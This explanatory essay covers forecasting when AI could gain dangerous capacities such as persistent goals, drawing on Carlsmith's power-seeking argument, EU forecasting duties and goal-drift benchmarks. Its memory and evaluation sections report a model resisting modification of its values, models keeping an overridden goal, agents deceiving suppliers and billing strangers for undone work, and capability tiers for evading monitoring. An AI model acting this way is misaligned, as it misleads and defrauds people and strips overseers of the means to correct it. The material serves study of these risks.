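# Forecasting When AI Could Acquire the Capacities That Would Make It Dangerous, Such as Persistent Goals

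## What is being forecast, and who needs the forecast

AI capability forecasting means estimating when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot yet do. Many forecasts concern economic milestones, such as when machines could do most paid work. Others concern capacities that could make an AI system dangerous through its own actions, not only through how people use it: making and carrying out plans, understanding its own situation, and pursuing an aim for a long time. A persistent goal is an aim that a system keeps pursuing through interruptions and changes of circumstance, without being told again.

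AI companies need such forecasts because safeguards take time to build and must be in place before the model that requires them. Governments need them for similar reasons, and the European Union has included a forecasting duty in its code of practice for the largest AI developers. This kind of forecasting is still young, and in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a literature review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration. Calibration is how closely the probabilities forecasters state match how often the events happen.

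### Why the argument depends on particular capacities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, contrasts AI that seeks power with contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it. Money, computing power and influence over people help with almost any objective. A system that makes plans, and whose picture of the world includes this fact, may therefore seek power as a means to a quite different end, and may resist attempts to stop it. This idea is called instrumental convergence. It does not apply to a system that does not plan, or that does not represent how power would help it. Such a system can still cause great harm, but Carlsmith argues that it can do only as much harm as the power it already has allows, and that people could more easily notice and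 correct the problem.

He lists three properties that a system needs before the argument applies in full.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking or persuasion. It need not match humans at everything.
- **Agentic planning.** The system has objectives, uses models of the world to work out plans that would achieve them, and then carries the plans out.
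- **Strategic awareness.** Those models of the world are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith's main example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He counts a system as an agentic planner if observers can predict its behaviour by supposing that it picks actions for their expected results, whatever algorithm it uses. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game to plan its moves, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a business plan on request qualifies only if it produces the text to advance some objective. He suggests that a strategically aware system could answer two questions about as well as a person can, and would use the answers in its planning: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen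 if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is not strategically aware because its model of the world covers only the board.

Carlsmith admits that these concepts are imprecise, and he considers this one of the most likely reasons his argument could be misleading. He also deliberately set a low threshold for capability, so the properties he lists are closer to necessary conditions for danger than to sufficient ones. Predicting that all three will exist by some year therefore doesn't amount to predicting a catastrophe by then.

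Persistent goals are not on the list. Carlsmith says he does not assume that a system's objectives are long-term or stay constant across circumstances, so a system that plans only when given a task still counts. He brings in time later, in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which sets out fuller prerequisites for "going rogue", his term for an AI seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.

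Some of these are conditions on agency. The system must be able to plan, and planning must actually drive its behaviour in the case at hand, which the ability alone doesn't guarantee. It must behave coherently enough over time to follow through on a plan it has chosen, and the plans it considers must include a rogue one. Other conditions concern motivation, Carlsmith's word for the criteria the system uses to choose among plans. At least part of that motivation must concern outcomes in the world, over a long enough period. In his example, a system has a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into extra computers might help in principle, but the system has no time to do it and then benefit from it. The length of time required depends on how quickly the system could gain and use power. Carlsmith expects the most worrying cases, those involving large amounts of resources, to require a fair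 amount of patience.

Persistence is therefore needed both in how far ahead an aim reaches and in how steadily the system acts on it. A system can have one without the other. It might form a five-year aim and drop it at the next interruption, or work steadily on a job that ends this afternoon.

The last conditions concern incentives. Even a patient, strategically aware planner will go rogue only if that looks better, by its own criteria, than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a roughly even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. For an AI system, the corresponding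 factors depend on its training and on the defences around it, which people can change.

Some of these conditions are much easier to forecast than others. Planning ability and strategic awareness are matters of capability, what a system can do when it tries, which shows up in test results. Whether planning drives behaviour, and how far ahead a system's aims reach, are largely matters of propensity, what it tends to do. The incentives depend on circumstances that trend lines don't capture. Carlsmith thinks that the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, will arise by default as AI develops, chiefly because companies want systems that can do long and complicated work. He is less sure how far ahead systems' aims will reach, since many useful tasks are short, and he considers the case for the incentive conditions much weaker.

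### Four dates

"When will AI be able to do this?" can refer to at least four dates. The first is when somebody could build a system with the capacity, with known methods and an affordable budget. The second is when somebody does build one. The third is when such systems come into wide use, and the fourth is when one of them does serious harm.

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how much the answers can differ. It breaks the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before: (1) by 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build systems with the three properties; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control;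 and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the first premise about 65% and all six together about 5%, so reading the 65% as a forecast of disaster would overstate his estimate thirteenfold. The two figures imply a probability of roughly 8% (0.05 / 0.65) for the other five premises, given the first. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to above 10%.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society, and they attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters to people answering about different stages. Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

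Forecasts should distinguish the date a company could build a system from the date it does, because a company may have the money and the methods and still hold off. It may also build a system and keep it in-house, so that outsiders learn of it months later. Forecasters usually predict an arrival date, the first date on which some AI system passes a stated test for the capacity. This is closest to the date the system is first built, though a system may have a capacity for a while before anyone tests for it.

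The four dates also don't have to fall in order, since harm could come before wide use. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, prescribes safeguards against dangers that include a model sabotaging safety-critical work inside the company that made it. This could happen before any customer had used the model, so the template sets separate precautions for developing a model, using it internally and releasing it. An employment ministry, by contrast, can wait for wide use. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should follow evidence about capabilities, while workforce policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear in the labour market.

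### A forecast is a spread of probability, usually with a condition attached

Nobody can name the day on which a capacity will arrive, so a useful forecast spreads probability over many dates. A forecaster might give a capacity a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and an 85% chance of ever arriving. (These figures, and those in the next example, are invented.) Newspapers tend to print only the median date, 2031, but the other figures matter as much. Someone preparing for an early arrival needs the 10% date. The forecaster also gives a 15% chance that the capacity never arrives, so there is no date by which arrival is 90% likely.

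Most forecasts also rest on a condition, stated or not. Sarma and colleagues state theirs: their analysis largely assumes that investment and technical progress continue on their present course. They name several things that could break it, including a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. The condition changes the number. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to arrival by 2030 if governments do not slow AI development, 20% if they do, and 70% to there being no slowdown. The unconditional forecast is then

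0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Two people who publish forecasts of 50% and 41% may hold the same beliefs if their forecasts assume different conditions. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts for a practical reason. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether any decision of hers would change it. A pair of forecasts, one for each policy, would help her choose between them.

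### Basic terms and kinds of evidence

In machine learning, a *model* is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on data in a process called training. (Carlsmith's phrase "models of the world" uses the word differently, for a system's internal picture of how things work.) Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

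*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic on two numbers. Forecasters follow training compute closely because developers have repeatedly obtained more capable models by using more of it.

*Effective compute* adjusts that count for better software. If new methods need 10²⁵ operations to reach a performance that used to take 4 × 10²⁵, a model trained that way has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ by the older standard. The adjustment lets forecasters compare models from different years on one scale.

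A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred programming problems, with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning top models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. They also note that test questions leak into training data.

An *AI agent* is a model with software around it that lets it act in repeated steps, such as running a program, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. The term describes a kind of product, so an AI agent does not necessarily engage in agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense, although he thinks existing agents already meet many of his prerequisites.

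Forecasters can't directly measure when a capacity will arrive, so they combine several kinds of evidence. Incentives indicate whether anyone has a reason to build the capacity, and research funding indicates which lines of work are staffed. Investment pays for chips and data centres, and so for future training compute, while revenue is evidence that customers find present systems worth paying for. Measured performance is the most direct evidence of the capacity itself, provided the test measures the right thing. Forecasters have to rely on expert judgement for whatever the other evidence leaves out, including how to weigh it. Sarma and colleagues see real predictive value in compute trends, because they follow from the economics of hardware, and in investment, because it reflects bets by people with their own money at stake.

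### The forecasting duty in the EU Code of Practice

One group of companies has committed to making forecasts of this kind. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special obligations on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers a voluntary way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, each signatory writes a framework that sorts every major risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier requires.

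For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) also requires the signatory to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. This forecast covers only when the signatory will first build such a model itself. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and it must include a justification covering assumptions and uncertainties. Signatories may also draw on combined forecasts and surveys that they produce with other providers.

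METR's template shows what an answer could look like. It has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a certain number of months, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until that happens, and for the reasons. Suppose a company fills in 30% within 12 months, with percentiles at 5, 20 and 60 months. Suppose also that the next tier requires stronger protection against theft of the model, which METR's template requires before such a model is developed, and that the work takes a year. If the company starts today, there is a 30% risk that the model will be ready before the protection is. To reduce that risk to 10%, the company would have to finish the work within five months. The early end of the distribution therefore matters more for deciding when to begin than the median of 20 months, which alone would suggest that the company has eight months to spare.

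What such a forecast predicts depends on how the tiers are defined. For loss of control, METR's template suggests a tier for models that can complete, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take human experts eight hours or more, or that make researchers more than twice as fast. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its framework under the Code, has three tiers for the same risk. At the second, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. At the third, it surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects, operates on its own for extended periods, and has enough situational awareness that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. These descriptions come close to Carlsmith's capacities, but they cover only what a model can do, and a model could reach the top tier without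 having any persistent goal. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. The public summary gives no dates for reaching the next tier, so outsiders cannot use it to score OpenAI's forecasts.

Under this arrangement, each company estimates its own progress while knowing little about its rivals'. Pooled forecasts could help with this weakness. The Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories meet the EU's AI Office, discussed pooled forecasts in March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no decision on them in its account of the 17 July meeting, which covered monitoring after release, clauses about responding to unsafe competitors, and copyright.

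The duty has limited legal force. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the Code binds only those who sign it. An amending law has since removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity. The AI Office can, however, enforce the Act itself. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

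Whoever receives the companies' estimates also needs their own view to check them against. When the chapter was published, the independent experts who led its drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development, and urged the Office to set up a foresight unit. By November 2026 the Office was doing at least some of this work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office presented its Advisory Forum with a survey of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

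## Turning "persistent goals" into something that can be observed and dated

To forecast when AI will have persistent goals, a forecaster must first define what would count as having them. Otherwise, two observers could watch the same system in 2028 and disagree about whether it had them. The forecast needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for later judging the question true or false. To write one, the forecaster splits the capacity into parts that an observer could see separately. She decides whose goal is at issue, and whether the question concerns what a system can do or what it tends to do. Then she sets a task, a duration, a pass mark, a number of runs and a deadline. Each of these choices can change the arrival date, some by years.

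### Four things the phrase can mean

- **Staying on task.** The system keeps to an assigned objective through a long job, despite distractions.
- **Carrying an aim over.** The system takes up the aim again in a new session, after the conversation in which it received the aim has ended.
- **Reaching beyond the task.** The aim concerns what happens after the current job is finished.
- **Resisting change.** The system acts to keep its aim when somebody tries to alter or remove it.

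It also matters whether a user stated the goal in the prompt or the system acquired it in training without anyone writing it down. Nearly all published measurements concern stated goals, because a tester who wrote the goal knows what to check for.

Capability and propensity call for different tests. A tester who wants to know whether an agent *can* hold an objective for a week should use the best prompt available. Testing whether it *tends* to hold on to aims means running it under ordinary conditions and counting how often it does so, without a prompt urging it to persist, since that would spoil the result.

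### Tests of goal drift

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic experiment on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. In the experiment, a language model manages a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, assigns it one goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives prices and buys or sells stocks. Each group of stocks serves either the assigned goal or a rival one, such as profit, so the trades show which goal the agent is following. The agent also receives unhappy emails from stakeholders and news articles praising the fund's competitors, but no message orders it to change its goal.

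The drift score compares the agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior when left alone. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into goal-serving stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

Arike and colleagues ran four models 20 times each: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four drifted over 30 steps when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

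In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the rival goal first, as a means to the assigned one, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write). At worst, it was slow to sell some stocks it had bought earlier.

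To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with filler of the same length. Drift mostly shrank, so conversation length alone does not explain it. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense messages. Agents seem to imitate whatever behaviour already fills their context, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

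Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Every newer model showed zero drift over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Several other models identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In the switching version, for example, they invested new money correctly but left the old holdings in place.

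The models of 2025 could already stay on task in a clean run, but many of them drifted when they continued from a transcript that contained drift. This matters because agents increasingly continue work that other agents began. Menon and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and when they moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, the transcript's effect depended heavily on the setting. Arike and colleagues had warned that the trading simulation was too easy to measure drift reliably in the best models of early 2025, so a perfect score on it in late 2026 would be weak evidence that a model resists drift.

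### Separating effort from ability

An agent that fails a long task may have lost the objective, or it may lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

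Suppose an agent must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In this invented example, random choice gives 15 cm on average, the agent's measured skills would allow 17.5 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its skills would allow, or 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1, even if its tower is short.

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each skill alone, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, then simulated an agent that applied all those skills in the larger task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task and three to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most models fell clearly short. Every model took fewer measurements when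 estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. A prompt telling the agent to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of each model. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught models to be brief and finish promptly, which competes with careful measuring. An agent that builds a tower carelessly may therefore be pursuing a second objective learned in training, rather than lacking an objective. Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often invented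 the environment's replies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It describes controlled changes to the agent's environment and the use of probes, simple classifiers that try to read information about the goal from the model's internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected it. A forecaster could test any claimed persistent goal in the same way, by adding a decoy and checking whether the agent follows it.

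### Consistent errors and random errors

If advanced systems tend to fail in scattered, inconsistent ways, persistent unwanted goals might arrive late or not at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, work from the Anthropic Fellows Program and several universities, argue for something close to this. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

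error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. If bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, the score is 0.08 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety-related behaviour. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. Averaging many answers reduced variance, as theory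 predicts, but an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo its steps and average over attempts. The researchers conclude that failures of future AI will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics attacked the step from the measurements to that conclusion. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that the measure is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent while hardly ever going wrong, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. He adds that small models in one experiment erred because they lacked ability, so their errors are not evidence of what they tended to aim for. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment leaves the conclusion open. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct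 failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that he trusts thought experiments about superintelligence less than simple measurements of how error components change. In another reply, the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

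The more exact name matters for persistent goals because the experiments compare separate attempts at the same question. A persistent goal requires consistency *within* one long attempt, which the experiments did not measure. An agent could adopt a different aim in each run and still pursue each one persistently. The finding about longer reasoning is still some evidence that long unwanted pursuits are harder to sustain than short ones. It is weak evidence about when AI could acquire persistent goals, since it comes from fairly short tasks and from models that companies have since replaced.

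### Simulated and real businesses

Longer tests exist, but they measure money rather than adherence to a goal. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run.

Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a simulated year. Agents start with $500 and deal with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. In February 2026, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

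That gap doesn't show that the agents stop pursuing their objective, because an agent could pursue profit all year and still negotiate badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for running several vending sites, notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why agents succeed or fail. Newer models also don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 averaged by its predecessor, Opus 5.

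Tests with real money have gone much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Almost all had put themselves to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours at a stretch. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models ran 15 real businesses between them, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business. It made no sales but spent very little.

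We can learn a lot about business skill from these results, but little about persistence. A sleeping agent may have dropped its objective, or it may be waiting for customers to reply. An agent can also rank first by doing almost nothing and losing the least, which doesn't show that it can keep working towards a goal. To measure persistence in such a setting, a tester would have to record each day whether the agent's actions still served the objective.

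### Memory, longer aims and resistance to change

Researchers have measured the other three parts of the capacity far less. Carrying an aim from one session to the next depends largely on where the system stores it. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish information that lasts only for a session, information in an external store that later sessions can read, and changes to the model's own parameters. Chatbots with memory and agents that write files already use external stores, while changing parameters after release (called continual learning) is still a subject of research. Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that a single test at release misses what happens afterwards, because copies of the same system meet different users and develop in different directions.

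An aim can also change while its wording stays the same. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives the example of an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest to people. If it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs and stores that belief, it would then apply the same values very differently. A test of memory should therefore check both whether the agent can repeat its aim and how it acts on it.

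None of the studies described here directly measures goals that extend beyond the task. Arike and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues both say they tested only goals given in the prompt. One possible test would offer an agent an action that disadvantages it now and benefits it only after its job has ended, then count how often it takes the action without being asked.

There is some evidence that models resist changes to their goals. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, tried to prevent its values from being modified, although no prompt had told it to. Menon and colleagues saw apparently similar behavior in some models when they had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard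 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether these models had failed to notice the change or had ignored it. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned before acting, which is better explained by imitation of its own past trades than by attachment to profit.

### Three criteria for the same phrase

A forecasting site could defensibly use any of the following rules to resolve the question "When will an AI system have persistent goals?"

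- **Week on task.** A tester publishes at least 20 runs of one system, each lasting seven days by the clock, with an objective stated once at the start and planned distractions throughout. In at least 80% of the runs, the agent is still acting on the objective on the last day.
- **Across sessions.** A system receives an objective, the session ends, and in a later session the system resumes work on it although nobody mentions it. The system may use notes that it stored itself.
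- **Unasked preservation.** Researchers document a system acting to keep an aim from being changed, without any instruction to do so. One case is enough.

By December 2026, the three rules produce different results. The unasked-preservation rule had been met by December 2024, when Greenblatt and colleagues published their experiment. The across-sessions rule has very probably been met, since agents can write an objective to a file and later read it back, but without a published trial the date could be 2025 or 2026. No published evidence shows that the week-on-task rule has been met. The two real-money tests stopped after about three days and did not score adherence to the task.

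Small changes in wording move these dates as well:

| Rule | Easier reading | Harder reading |
|---|---|---|
| Week on task | Simulated time counts: met by May 2025, when Arike and colleagues reported Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs | Seven days by the clock: not shown by December 2026 |
| Across sessions | The system's own notes count: very probably met in 2025 or 2026 | The aim must survive in the model's parameters: not shown |
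| Unasked preservation | One case in an experiment: met by December 2024 | It happens in most trials, under ordinary conditions: not shown |

The dates given by the three rules as written span at least two years, and nobody yet knows how much more. The most alarming rule was met first, largely because it requires only one case, while the week-on-task rule requires reliability.

The choice of pass mark also affects the forecast date. Suppose an agent has the same chance of dropping its objective on each day of a run, and stays on task in 80% of one-day runs. It would stay on task in only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of week-long runs. To reach 80% over a week, the rate at which it drops objectives must fall to a seventh of its current level. If that rate halves every six months (an invented figure), this would take about 17 months. Raising the pass mark from 80% to 95% of week-long runs would add another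 13 months. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, since Menon and colleagues found that drift already in the transcript tends to produce more drift.

Requiring more runs makes a system less likely to pass by luck. Suppose a system stays on task in only 65% of runs. If the tester does five runs and requires four successes, it will pass 43% of the time. With 20 runs and 16 successes required, it will pass only 12% of the time. Vending-Bench 2 averages five or six runs per model, too few for a rule like this.

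### How such criteria go wrong

Tests can make a capacity seem to emerge later than it did. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a system's best performance, and under-elicitation means doing too little of it. In experiments by Arike and colleagues, a few added sentences made the difference between heavy drift and very little. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, after taking over a drifted run, adhered imperfectly to the goal until the prompt stated explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve it. A forecaster who had seen only the results from the weaker prompt would have dated the capacity to some later model. A capability criterion should therefore accept the best result from any reasonable setup, and a failed test should count only against that setup until others have tried to do better.

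The opposite mistake is to treat one incident as evidence of a reliable capacity. The experiment with Claude 3 Opus shows that a model can act to keep its values, but not how often models do so, whether newer ones still do, or whether they could keep it up for long. Establishing what systems usually do requires a rate that includes failed attempts.

Forecasters can also fool themselves by setting the threshold after they have seen the result. Menon and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing measure for their prompt-rewriting experiment because the models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. That did little harm because hardly any run fell in between, but in a forecast, choosing the threshold afterwards would let someone declare the capacity present or absent at will. Forecasters also need to choose the scoring rule in advance, because the same run could pass under one rule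 and fail under another. Arike and colleagues add up investments over the whole test, so an early lapse still counts at the end, whereas Menon and colleagues score the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself returns to zero.

Finally, behaviour that follows from the prompt can look as if it comes from the system's own goal. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers in the vending simulation, and one of Bottleneck Labs' agents billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Both groups had told the agents to make as much money as they could. The deception is worrying evidence of the means these models will use, but the goal came from the testers. A simple control is to repeat the run without the instruction, or with the opposite one. If the behaviour disappears, the prompt was probably its source.

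### Whether a model has goals at all

Some sceptics hold that attributing goals to a model is only a useful way to describe it. Arike and colleagues adopt a version of this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a complex system as a rational agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour. They make no claims about what goes on inside their models. Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility that language models "aren't best understood as agents at all". If the sceptics are right, there is no fact about when models will "have" persistent goals, so a forecast of it can't be right or wrong.

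Behaviour is enough to settle a forecast, even if we don't know which theory of the agent's mind is right. We can record whether an agent still buys low-emission stocks at step 30, and a fund loses the same money whichever theory is correct.

The sceptic still has a point about situations nobody has tested. If "pursues profit" merely summarises 30 steps of trading, it may not help predict how the system would behave in a hospital or a laboratory. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest one way to judge whether the description is justified, which is to check whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many simple goals that reward only a few outcomes. They tried this in toy environments, which is far from testing a commercial agent. Evidence from inside a model may eventually help too. Until then, a criterion deserves more trust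 if it requires the same behaviour in several unrelated settings, including some that the developer did not know about in advance.

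## Judging whether developers have reason to build it

A company that could build a system with persistent goals must also want to. Its reasons for wanting to are evidence about the arrival date, and they affect the forecast in two places:

P(arrival by a date) = P(somebody could build it by then) × P(somebody does, given that they could).

A strong incentive makes companies more likely to build a capacity once they know how, because they seldom leave a profitable product unbuilt. It may also make them more likely to learn how, by attracting money for researchers, chips and training runs, but money can't guarantee a discovery. People have wanted a cure for the common cold for centuries and still don't have one. An incentive is therefore good evidence that companies will try to build a capacity, but much weaker evidence that they will be able to build it.

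In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that somebody could build a certain system by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that, if so, somebody would. Her forecast that it will be built by then is 24%. If she learns that customers would pay a great deal for the system, she might raise the 60% to 95%, which takes the forecast to 38%. However good the business case, her forecast can't go above 40% unless she also raises her estimate of the chance that the system is technically possible by then.

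### Three reasons to expect planning systems

Carlsmith gives three arguments that developers will have incentives to build systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness. He uses "incentive" broadly. If people pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Developers can therefore have an incentive to build systems with a dangerous property that no customer wants.

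His first argument is that these capacities are useful. Much of the work people want done, such as selling a product or running an experiment, means bringing about a particular result in a complicated and unfamiliar setting with little room for trial and error. Choosing actions by their expected results is a powerful, general way to do that. Strategic awareness also helps, since a system that understands its situation can deal with people and recognise its options. Systems without these capacities would leave much valuable work undone. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

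In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that people will want AI systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, because specifying what a system should do in every possible situation would be prohibitively expensive. Similarly, a lawyer with a noisy car tells the mechanic to fix the noise, because working out and explaining each step of the repair would cost more.

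The second argument concerns training methods. Many useful tasks have little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to build a general system that learns new tasks quickly. The best way to build such a system may be to train a planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task. Carlsmith adds that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation when it is trained on large amounts of internet text.

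Third, the capacities may arise as by-products. A system trained hard enough on a task that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text, could learn to plan internally without its designers noticing. It could also infer strategically important facts from harmless ones, and several simple systems could together behave like an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, combines this argument with the first, saying that AI companies build agents because their users want them and that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven anyway.

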